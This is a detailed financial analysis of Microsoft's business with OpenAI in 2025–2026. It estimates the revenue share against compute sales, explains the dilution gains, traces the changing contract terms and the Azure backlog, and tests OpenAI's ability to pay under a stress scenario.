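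Microsoft doesn't publish its profit margin on sales to OpenAI. The nearest substitute is the margin of the Intelligent Cloud segment, which includes Azure. In its press release for the December 2025 quarter, Microsoft (2026) reported segment revenue of $32.9 billion and direct costs of $13.6 billion. The segment's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after direct costs, was therefore 59%, down from 63% a year earlier.

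The margin on new business was lower still, at about 43%: the segment's revenue rose by $7.4 billion over the year, and its direct costs rose by $4.2 billion. OpenAI accounted for a large part of Azure's growth, which suggests that the margin on its business is closer to 43% than to 59%. It could be even lower, because very large customers usually negotiate discounts and the segment also includes server software that costs little to supply.

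Suppose the revenue share is $4 billion with no direct cost, and the other $20 billion of revenue earns a 43% gross margin, or $8.6 billion. The revenue share would then be 17% of total revenue but 32% of total gross profit.

On margins alone, an investor should prefer the revenue share. Ader's preference for services makes more sense as a judgement about how long the revenue will last. The revenue share has a cap and an end date, and no other customer can take over the payments. If OpenAI stops renting a data centre, Microsoft can rent it to someone else, provided there is enough demand.

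### Estimating the revenue share

The estimate multiplies OpenAI's revenue from July 2025 to June 2026 by the percentage of it that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Microsoft's filing gives neither number, so both have to come from leaks and press reports.

The percentage is the better established of the two. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* (Zitron) traces the 20% rate to an October 2024 report by The Information, and *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) still gives it as a fifth in June 2026. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI said that the revenue share was unchanged and had always covered OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers, so sales through a partner such as Amazon would count too.

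OpenAI's revenue for the period is harder to calculate because its accounts follow the calendar year. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the 2025 total from leaked audited accounts, which Zitron says the Financial Times verified. Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025) gives the figure for the first half of that year, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion* gives the figure for the first half of 2026.

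| OpenAI's revenue | Amount | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | $13.07 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| January to June 2025 | $4.3 billion | Press report of figures given to shareholders |
| July to December 2025 | $8.8 billion | Subtraction |
| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion | Press report of figures given to investors |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | Press report of figures given to investors |
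| July 2025 to June 2026 | $21.2 billion | Sum of the last three periods |

A 20% share of $21.2 billion is $4.2 billion. That leaves $19.9 billion of the $24.1 billion for everything else, so services would make up about 82% of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI.

Leaked payment records suggest a smaller revenue share. Zitron lists payments of $493.8 million for 2024 and $454.7 million for the first half of 2025, or 13% and 11% of OpenAI's reported revenue for those periods. His list covers only one quarter of Microsoft's fiscal 2026, July to September 2025, with payments of $411.1 million. If OpenAI earned a little under half of its second-half revenue in that quarter, the rate was about 10%.

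Zitron suspected that OpenAI's revenue was lower than the press had reported, and did not see how it could reach the $13 billion it expected for 2025. The audited accounts he later obtained show revenue of $13.07 billion, so low revenue does not explain the small payments.

### Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a share of revenue. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft sent OpenAI roughly 20% of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The leaked revenue-share amounts are net of those payments.

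However, subtracting Microsoft's payments to OpenAI doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. At 20%, OpenAI would have owed $860 million for the first half of 2025, about $405 million more than the leaked amount. The audited accounts show Microsoft paying OpenAI only $303 million in the whole of 2025. OpenAI may have recorded some of Microsoft's payments in another way, or the 20% may not apply to all of its revenue, but nothing published so far resolves this.

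The lowest leaked rate, 10.6% for the first half of 2025, provides a cautious lower limit. Applied to the full $21.2 billion, it gives a revenue share of $2.2 billion. The likely range for fiscal 2026 is then:

| Rate | Revenue share | Everything else, mostly compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.6%, from the leaked payments | $2.2 billion (9%) | $21.9 billion (91%) |
| 20%, as reported | $4.2 billion (18%) | $19.9 billion (82%) |

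Whether the lower or upper estimate is closer depends partly on how Microsoft recorded its payments to OpenAI, which stopped under the April 2026 terms. Under US accounting rules, a company that pays a customer must deduct the payment from revenue, unless it receives a separate product or service worth at least that much in return. Microsoft received the right to sell OpenAI's models, so it probably treated the payments as a cost, like other royalties. If so, the $24.1 billion includes the full revenue share and the upper estimate is better, provided the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's sales.

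If Microsoft did deduct its payments, the $24.1 billion understates what OpenAI paid. The difference between 20% and 10.6% of OpenAI's revenue from July 2025 to April 2026 is about $1.6 billion. Adding that to both OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's AI total would raise the 70% estimate to about 72%. The annual report doesn't make clear whether Microsoft deducted its payments, since "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments" could describe the figure either before or after a deduction.

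This problem does not arise in the quarter from July to September 2026, because Microsoft no longer owed OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's own revenue for that quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A 20% share of that would be $2 billion. Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI, so about $8 billion would be for services.

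### What OpenAI buys

The leaked accounts also show how OpenAI classified its spending with Microsoft in calendar 2025. Of the $17.2 billion total, $10.59 billion went to research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. Another $6.05 billion was cost of revenue, the expense of serving customers. Sales, marketing and administration made up the remaining $0.57 billion.

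These categories probably explain why some of the August articles listed "model development" as a separate kind of payment. OpenAI develops models by renting compute, so most of that money would be part of its Azure bill.

The accounts don't show the revenue share separately. It is probably included in cost of revenue, since it rises with sales. In that case, OpenAI spent well under $6.05 billion on running models for its customers. But according to the earlier leak, it spent $8.67 billion on inference (running finished models) in just the first nine months of 2025. Both documents can be right only if OpenAI counts a lot of inference as research, for example when it runs models to test them or to generate training data.

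The leaked total of $17.2 billion is a useful check on Microsoft's figures because it comes from OpenAI's side of the same transactions. The steady-growth assumption is that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI grew by 24% a quarter throughout 2025 and 2026, which would put revenue for calendar 2025 at about $15.7 billion. The leaked total is about 10% higher, so OpenAI's spending was probably higher in 2025, and grew more slowly afterwards, than the assumption implies.

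CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a public listing. Its prospectus could provide better numbers, but might still not give the exact split. If OpenAI used the same categories as in the leaked accounts, the prospectus would show what the spending was for, but readers would still have to estimate how much of it was revenue share.

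### How a shrinking stake produced a gain

Microsoft had $6.5 billion of net gains on its OpenAI investment in fiscal 2026, mostly because its stake shrank, to about 25% by the end of June.

A falling percentage can produce a gain because the company has more assets after it sells new shares. In a simplified example:

1. An investor owns 30% of a company whose net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) are $10 billion. The investor's part is $3 billion.
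2. The company sells new shares to outsiders for $10 billion in cash. The outsiders receive a sixth of the company, so the first investor's stake falls from 30% to 25%.
3. The company's net assets are now $20 billion. The investor's 25% of that is $5 billion.
4. The investor records a gain of $2 billion, although it has sold nothing and received no money.

Accountants call this a dilution gain. It arises because the outsiders paid much more per share than the company's recorded net assets per share. If they had paid less, the investor would have recorded a loss.

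Microsoft's actual calculation is based on what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets, not simply on its percentage of the shares. Microsoft books the change in that amount from one period to the next. OpenAI's operating losses reduce that amount, while new money from other investors can increase it. The $6.5 billion is the dilution gains minus Microsoft's share of the losses, so the gains alone must have been larger.

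Microsoft's net income for October to December 2025 rose 60% on a year earlier, but only 23% without the effect of its OpenAI investment. Little or none of the gain on that investment was cash. Microsoft subtracted $9.9 billion of gains on investments and derivatives from net income when calculating its operating cash flow for the quarter.

The accounting gain is also a poor guide to what the stake is worth. CBS News gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion in June 2026, and a quarter of that would be $213 billion. At the end of December 2025, Microsoft's balance sheet listed its "equity and other investments" in all companies, including OpenAI, at $21.2 billion. The equity method follows OpenAI's recorded assets and losses instead of the price investors would pay for its shares.

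### Whether the revenue is circular

The simplest version of the circularity charge is that Microsoft's own investment comes back to it as revenue. Zitron's broader charge is that Microsoft built data centres for a customer that can't cover its bills from its own sales, and now presents those bills as growth in AI. Zitron calls OpenAI "one very large and very unsustainable company". If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would be left paying for unused data centres.

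That is a serious risk, but it isn't circular revenue. Microsoft pays chip makers and builders for its data centres and owns what they supply, so OpenAI can't use that money to pay its Azure bill.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI could return to the company as revenue, but it is too small to explain the $24.1 billion total. Even if OpenAI had saved all $11.9 billion and spent it on Azure in fiscal 2026, the other $12.2 billion would have had to come from elsewhere.

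Microsoft also finances OpenAI by waiting for payment. According to the leaked accounts, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025. Microsoft reported that OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion by June 2026. This $2.3 billion increase in credit is more than ten times the roughly $0.2 billion of new investment in those six months.

This looks like ordinary credit to a fast-growing customer. Assuming steady growth, each balance equals a little over two months of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI, so the debt grew because the bills grew, and there is no sign that OpenAI was taking longer to pay. Microsoft's usual terms are 30 to 60 days. The balance may also include services supplied but not yet billed.

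OpenAI's customers paid it about $21.2 billion in fiscal 2026, and little of that seems to have come from its investors. In calendar 2025, Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million and SoftBank, another major investor, paid it $867 million. These two payments made up 9% of OpenAI's revenue that year.

Zitron is right, though, that OpenAI's sales don't cover its costs. Its revenue was $21.2 billion, which was $2.9 billion less than the revenue Microsoft alone recorded from it, and OpenAI also had to pay wages and other suppliers. Investors had to provide the difference, and some of them, such as Amazon, also sell computing to OpenAI. Money can therefore circulate through the industry even if little of Microsoft's own cash returns to it.

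The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the wider financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. The report also says that AI investment has supported global growth. Much of the financing is debt. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

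The Bank is concerned about how losses would spread, not whether the sales are real. Microsoft could suffer several of those losses at once. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, it would probably cut its research computing, the largest item in the leaked accounts, because that spending brings in no immediate revenue. Microsoft would be less likely to collect what OpenAI owes it, and its shares in OpenAI would lose value. The revenue share would hold up better, since it depends on how much OpenAI's customers spend.

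## Checking what binds OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud

OpenAI has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services and to paying Microsoft a share of its own sales through 2030, up to a limit. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft gave up most of its other means of keeping OpenAI's computing on Azure.

### The October 2025 agreement

Before October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft turned a contract down. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that Microsoft gave up this right and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure. On a results call the day after the companies announced the deal, Satya Nadella called the $250 billion "incremental" (Microsoft, 2025), meaning it came on top of what OpenAI had already contracted to buy.

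Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future cloud contracts in exchange for a fixed amount of business. That right was worth less than it sounds, because Microsoft could use it only when it had computing power to sell. On the same call, Amy Hood said she expected Microsoft to be short of capacity until at least June 2026.

Three other terms covered OpenAI's revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. They were to last until 2030, or until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) if that came first. AGI loosely means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Nadella told analysts that he didn't expect AGI, as the contract defined it, any time soon.

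### The February 2026 statement

In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon's cloud, AWS, would be the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI's agent platform, Frontier. A joint statement from Microsoft and OpenAI the same day left their own terms unchanged but gave more detail on what Azure's exclusivity covered.

Azure was the only cloud that could host "stateless" APIs for OpenAI's models. A stateless API keeps no record of earlier requests, so each request has to contain everything the model needs. If a customer used one of these APIs through Amazon, the request would still run on Azure. The companies also said that Frontier would stay on Azure. Microsoft would therefore be paid for computing even when Amazon made the sale, and would also collect its revenue share.

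Because of the word "stateless", the exclusivity didn't clearly cover services that store an AI agent's progress, which an agent needs when it works on a task for several days. Foley reports that Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

### The April 2026 terms

Two months later the companies dropped the exclusivity altogether. The table compares the October terms with those that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April.

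| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | A further $250 billion | Not mentioned |
| Hosting of OpenAI's API | Azure only, until AGI or through 2030 | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share | Until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2030, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Continued | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032, not exclusive |

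The change in hosting matters most for Microsoft's revenue. Suppose OpenAI collects $100 from a customer that uses its API through Amazon, and running the model costs OpenAI $40. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft received the $40 for computing plus a $20 revenue share, at the reported rate of 20%. Under the April terms, the model can run on Amazon's machines, in which case Microsoft receives only the $20.

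Even the $20 depends on the cap, and the announcement doesn't give its amount. At the September 2026 rate of about $2 billion a quarter, the revenue share would total $34 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. If less than that remained under the cap, the payments would end early even if OpenAI's sales didn't grow. In return, the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's "technology progress", which Foley takes to mean the AGI clause is gone.

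Azure remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products go there first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. The launch rule doesn't set how much OpenAI spends. OpenAI could launch a product on Azure, offer it on Amazon soon afterwards and still comply.

The April announcement doesn't say whether the $250 billion commitment still stands. The best public evidence that it does is Microsoft's backlog.

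### How to read the backlog

Microsoft's backlog is revenue that business customers have committed to but Microsoft hasn't yet recorded. The backlog in its annual report includes unearned revenue (services it has billed but not yet supplied) and amounts it will bill later. If a company signs a three-year contract for $30 million and pays the first $10 million at the start, the backlog rises by $30 million. A year later, $20 million is left. A customer that pays for what it uses, with no commitment, adds nothing to the backlog.

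The backlog total depends partly on Microsoft's judgement about the "potential renegotiation of commitments" and other factors. On the January 2026 call, Hood said that Microsoft reports the backlog "net of reserves", so it presumably leaves out some commitments that it doubts will become revenue.

The backlog rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December, the quarter Microsoft added OpenAI's new commitment. The $233 billion increase is less than the $250 billion OpenAI had promised, even though Anthropic also made a large Azure commitment that quarter. Reserves could explain some of the shortfall, but the backlog also shrinks as Microsoft supplies services under older contracts, so the figures don't show whether Microsoft counted the full $250 billion.

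Microsoft also reports how soon the backlog should become revenue. In June 2026 the backlog was $678 billion, with an average duration of 2.3 years, and Microsoft expected to record roughly 30% of it, about $203 billion, within twelve months. The average is weighted by value, so a contract for $100 million of services in one year and another $100 million in four years would have an average duration of two and a half years.

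Customers differ widely around this average. Hood said in January that contracts for Microsoft 365 and business software typically last three years, while Azure contracts run longer. OpenAI's part of the backlog will therefore probably take longer than the rest to become revenue.

The growth rate of the backlog will soon become misleading. In September 2026 the backlog was $677 billion, up 73% on a year earlier, according to Microsoft's press release. The September 2025 total predates the $250 billion commitment, but the December 2025 total includes it. If the backlog is still $677 billion in December 2026, its growth rate will therefore drop from 73% to 8% without any customer cancelling.

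### OpenAI's part of the backlog

Microsoft last published OpenAI's share of its backlog in January 2026, when Hood said that about 45% of the December total, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. When an analyst asked about this exposure, she replied that the more important number was the other 55%, which came from a wide range of customers and was growing 28% a year.

In her prepared remarks in April and July, Hood gave the growth of the backlog without OpenAI instead of OpenAI's share. The July figures are enough to calculate a minimum:

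1. The backlog grew 84% to $678 billion in the year to June 2026, so it was about $368 billion in June 2025.
2. Without OpenAI, it grew 25%. If OpenAI had no backlog at all in June 2025, the other customers' $368 billion grew to about $461 billion.
3. That leaves $217 billion for OpenAI in June 2026, or 32% of the total.

The true share must be higher, because OpenAI already had some backlog in June 2025, which can be estimated from the January figures. Other customers' backlog was about $344 billion in December 2025, after growing 28% in a year, so it was about $269 billion in December 2024. The total in December 2024 was $298 billion, so OpenAI's part was about $29 billion. If it was still $29 billion in June 2025, OpenAI's backlog in June 2026 was about $254 billion, or 37% of the total.

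Another way to estimate the share is to subtract what OpenAI used from the $281 billion. Assuming steady growth and a 20% revenue share, OpenAI bought about $12 billion of services from Microsoft in the first half of 2026. If it signed no new contracts, $269 billion was left in June, or 40% of the total.

| End of | Total backlog | Due within 12 months | OpenAI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
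| December 2025 | $625 billion | About 25% | About 45% (published) |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | About 25% | At least 37%, probably 42–44% |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | About 30% | At least 32%, probably 37–40% |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | About 30% | About 39%, if OpenAI signed nothing new |

The March estimates use the same methods, with figures from Microsoft's April call. The September estimate is the weakest because the press release doesn't include a growth rate that excludes OpenAI. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 call, mentions a large new Azure commitment but doesn't name the customer. If the customer was OpenAI, OpenAI's share would be higher.

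OpenAI's share fell mainly because other customers signed more contracts. In July, Hood attributed all of the backlog's growth since March to customers other than frontier model companies. The estimates suggest that most or all of the $250 billion commitment survived the April changes. If the companies had cancelled it, OpenAI's backlog would have fallen to a few tens of billions of dollars by June, far below the minimum of $217 billion.

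### The timetable and exit terms

Nadella announced the $250 billion commitment without a schedule or cancellation terms, and the February and April statements don't mention it. Those terms determine how firm the commitment is. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, the customer pays a minimum amount each year whether or not it uses the service. A looser agreement might let OpenAI spend the money later if its sales disappoint.

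The average duration of Microsoft's backlog gives a rough idea of how long OpenAI's committed spending will last. The average was about two years in September 2025, before OpenAI's commitment was added, and about two and a half years in December. If the average for other customers stayed at two years, OpenAI's had to be about 3.1 years to raise the overall average that much. At a constant rate, OpenAI's spending would then last just over six years, until early 2032. If spending rises over time, it would end sooner, perhaps in 2031. The published durations are rounded, so these dates could be wrong by a year or so.

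Hood's remarks about chips are consistent with such a long period. She said some of Microsoft's largest customers, which she didn't name, had contracts covering the entire useful life of the AI chips they rent. Microsoft uses a useful life of up to six years for these chips in its accounts.

OpenAI would have to spend more than it does now to use up its commitment by then. It bought about $8 billion of services in the September 2026 quarter and had an estimated $261 billion of backlog left:

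| Growth in OpenAI's purchases per quarter | Time to use up $261 billion |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 8 years |
| 5% | Just under 5 years |
| 10% | About 3.5 years |

Even at 5% or 10% growth, OpenAI would buy only $36–41 billion of services over the next twelve months. That is at most about a fifth of the $203 billion that Microsoft expects to record from its backlog in that time. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's contracted revenue for the coming year is therefore much smaller than its 39% share of the whole backlog. Most of the uncertainty about OpenAI's commitment concerns revenue after 2027.

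The long timetable also gives Microsoft some protection. In October 2025 Hood said that large contracts have delivery dates spread over several years, and that Microsoft doesn't have to install the chips for each part until that part begins. If OpenAI ran into trouble in 2028, Microsoft could stop ordering chips for the later parts, although it might already have built the data centres.

Microsoft might not fully enforce even a strict contract. The two companies rewrote their agreement twice in six months. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so insisting on payments that OpenAI couldn't afford would damage its own investment. Microsoft would probably agree to a smaller or slower commitment instead, so the $250 billion is better read as a plan with strong legal backing than as guaranteed income.

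### OpenAI's contracts with other clouds

OpenAI was buying computing from other cloud providers well before the April changes. Foley reports that it agreed in summer 2025 to run some of its services on Google's cloud, but gives no amount. The Amazon deal of February 2026 includes 2 gigawatts of computing capacity (measured by the electricity it needs) on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in return. For comparison, Microsoft added about 1 gigawatt for all its customers in the June 2026 quarter.

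OpenAI's 2025 contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon were worth about $360 billion at signing, based on published or reported values, well above its $250 billion commitment to Azure. Its agreements with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, came to as much as $22.4 billion by September. That month, the press reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027. In November, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years.

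So far, OpenAI seems to be spending on these contracts in addition to Azure, not instead of it. OpenAI made the Google, CoreWeave and Oracle deals while Microsoft still had its right of first refusal, so Microsoft had presumably declined the work or been unable to supply it. Nadella suggested as much in October 2025, when he told analysts that Microsoft didn't want to build data centres as if it only hosted one fast-growing internet company. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has also kept rising, and AlphaSense reports that demand for Azure still exceeded supply in October.

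This could change when Microsoft has capacity to spare. OpenAI will then be able to compare prices, and the April terms let it serve customers from whichever cloud is cheapest. The $250 billion commitment would still support OpenAI's current spending on Azure, but the announced terms don't reserve its additional computing for Microsoft. If all of that went to Amazon and Oracle, Microsoft would keep about $8 billion a quarter in sales of services but lose the source of roughly half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026.

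## Testing whether OpenAI can keep paying, and what Microsoft would lose

OpenAI can probably pay Microsoft through 2027 with money it already has. After that it will need either much more revenue or a lot of new money from investors, and in late 2026 it was having trouble with both.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

In the September 2026 quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The quarter before, it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. Even so, its spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $2.50 to $2.10.

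The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, including employees' pay in shares. A later article, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), puts the September quarter's loss at about $13.5 billion with that pay included. Paying employees in shares is a cost to OpenAI's owners, but it doesn't use cash that OpenAI could spend on its Azure bill.

Cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash payments exceed its receipts, is a better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In February it had expected to burn only $25 billion in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

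The 2027 forecast assumes that OpenAI's revenue will triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion. The 2026 figure looks safe. OpenAI took in $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and a fourth quarter at its current pace of about $50 billion a year would add $12.5 billion. Revenue would then have to grow by about 32% every quarter to reach $105 billion in 2027.

OpenAI grew faster than that in the September quarter, by almost 50%, but then seems to have stalled. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below what it had hoped for, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The article relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, who blamed a disappointing launch of the model GPT-6.2. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and annualised revenue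 is partly a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products.

OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. An earlier article, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), reported that in August advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is only about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

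If revenue grows less than planned, OpenAI will burn more cash. Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply that OpenAI plans to spend about $145 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, OpenAI would burn $75 billion at the same level of spending. The actual burn would be somewhat lower, because OpenAI would owe Microsoft a smaller revenue share and would need less computing to serve its customers.

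### How long the money would last

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet" at the end of September, Radar Digital reports. The phrase usually refers to cash and investments that a company can sell quickly. Supposing that it does here, and that OpenAI burns $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026, the money would run down as follows without any new funding:

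| Revenue in 2027 | Cash burn in 2027 | Left at the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $105 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | $40 billion | $75 billion |
| $70 billion, same spending | $75 billion | $40 billion |
| $50 billion, same spending | $95 billion | $20 billion |

Even with no growth, OpenAI would have enough money for the year. The table would overstate OpenAI's ability to pay if part of the $130 billion is in assets it can't easily spend.

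The years after 2027 are harder to fund. In a July presentation, OpenAI told investors it expected to burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, according to Dina. Subtracting $85 billion for the first two years leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. With $75 billion in hand at the start of 2028, OpenAI would still have to raise about $118 billion. This estimate is rough because the July plan predates the latest forecasts.

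OpenAI's computing commitments total an estimated $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly from October 2026, that would be about $176 billion a year, three and a half times OpenAI's current annualised revenue. Microsoft is one of several suppliers OpenAI has committed to pay. The estimated $261 billion that OpenAI still has to spend on Azure equals about a third of the total, though some of it may come due after 2030.

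Raising more money has become difficult for OpenAI. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it now seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that it had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion by early December. Borrowing is also expensive, because no major agency has given OpenAI a credit rating.

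The funding round matters more as a sign of investors' willingness to fund OpenAI than for the cash, since the full $20 billion would cover less than half of the company's 2026 cash burn. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready to list on the stock market in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). A listing could raise much more than the funding round. Anthropic raised over $100 billion when it listed in November, but it had revenue of $17 billion in the September quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million, so its listing doesn't show that investors would finance OpenAI's losses on the same scale.

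### What the unpaid balance shows

Customers in financial trouble often start by paying late. The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026 to $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which cites Microsoft's quarterly filing via TechCrunch.

Analysts usually convert such a balance into days of sales. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged $66 million a day in fiscal 2026, so the $6.0 billion balance equaled about 91 days of sales. In the September quarter, revenue averaged $109 million a day, so the $7.2 billion balance equaled about 66 days. It looks as if OpenAI began paying about 25 days faster.

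OpenAI probably hadn't started paying more slowly. The June balance consists mostly of recent bills, which were larger than the year's average because OpenAI's purchases were growing. Dividing the balance by the year's average daily revenue therefore overstates how long the bills had gone unpaid. Assuming steady growth, revenue from OpenAI was about $8.1 billion in the June quarter, or $89 million a day. At that rate, the $6.0 billion balance would equal 67 days of revenue, almost the same as in September.

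A balance equal to 66 days of purchases fits ordinary billing. If Microsoft bills OpenAI at the end of each month and gives it 30 days to pay, then on 30 September OpenAI would owe for all of September and perhaps also for August, whose bill would just be falling due. It could therefore owe for up to 61 days of purchases without having paid late. With 60 days to pay, it could owe for about 90 days.

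The balances also imply that OpenAI paid about $8.8 billion in the September quarter, assuming Microsoft didn't write off or offset any of the debt. OpenAI owed $6.0 billion at the start of the quarter, incurred another $10 billion in charges for services and revenue share, and owed $7.2 billion at the end.

Neither balance is a sign of distress, but they don't show that OpenAI is financially healthy, because a company can pay its bills on time with investors' money until that money runs out. The warning signs would be a balance that grew faster than sales for several quarters, a large provision for bad debts, or debt moved into long-term receivables, which Microsoft doesn't expect to collect within a year. Microsoft's long-term receivables from all customers rose only from $5.2 billion to $5.5 billion in fiscal 2026, so Microsoft can't have postponed much of OpenAI's bill that way.

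### A stress example: revenue from OpenAI falls by half

Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter, a pace of $40 billion a year. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that the pace fell to $20 billion a year.

Microsoft's total revenue that quarter was $92.3 billion, or $369 billion a year, so losing $20 billion a year would cut its revenue by 5.4%. Its operating income was $45.9 billion, or $184 billion a year. If Microsoft saved no costs, operating income would fall by the full $20 billion, or 10.9%. The fall would be 12.3% using the June quarter's lower operating income of $40.6 billion, from a press release by Microsoft (2026).

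These are upper limits, because Microsoft would save some electricity and could rent the machines to others. It couldn't resell the revenue share, though. If the revenue share is a fifth of the $20 billion, Microsoft would lose $4 billion of that and $16 billion of computing sales:

| What Microsoft does with the freed capacity | Lost revenue | Fall in operating income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves it idle and saves nothing | $20 billion (5.4%) | 10.9% |
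| Leaves it idle and saves $1.6 billion on power | $20 billion (5.4%) | 10.0% |
| Rents out half at the old price | $12 billion (3.3%) | 6.5% |
| Rents out all of it at 20% less | $7.2 billion (2.0%) | 3.9% |

Even if Microsoft found no new customers, its losses would shrink over time. It would stop replacing old machines, and once they had worn out it would lose only the profit it used to make on them. At the 43% gross margin estimated earlier for new cloud business, that profit is about $7 billion a year. Adding $4 billion of lost revenue share brings the total to about $11 billion a year, or 6% of operating income.

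The example leaves out any one-off losses on OpenAI's unpaid bills and on Microsoft's stake in the company.

Azure's growth would fall much more than Microsoft's profit. Azure's revenue rose 48% in the September quarter, from about $22.4 billion a year earlier to $33.2 billion. If revenue from OpenAI had been half as large, Azure would have brought in $4–5 billion less, depending on whether the revenue share counts as Azure revenue, and would have grown 26–30%. Investors value Microsoft largely on how fast its cloud business grows, so its share price could fall by more than the 11% in the example.

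### Whether other customers could use the data centres

Microsoft's capital expenditure was above $145 billion in fiscal 2026, including leased data centres and equipment. The cash it paid for property and equipment was $115.9 billion, which is why both figures appear in press reports. *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion* puts capital expenditure at $41 billion in the June quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that it rose to $45.2 billion in the September quarter and that Microsoft had told investors to expect about $175 billion for calendar 2026.

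Zitron argues that Microsoft has built all this for one client and has gained little else from it. His argument has some support, because OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue and AI is the main reason for the spending. If no other customer wants computing on that scale, Microsoft will own a lot of expensive equipment that loses value every year.

A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's current purchases need much less equipment than Zitron implies. OpenAI buys about $32 billion of services a year at the September pace. With a 43% gross margin, these cost Microsoft about $18 billion to supply. If three quarters of that cost is depreciation on equipment that lasts five years, the equipment cost about $68 billion to buy. That is roughly a quarter of the $261 billion that Zitron counts since the start of 2022. The estimate leaves out data centres that Microsoft is still building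 for OpenAI's later purchases. Including them could raise the share considerably.

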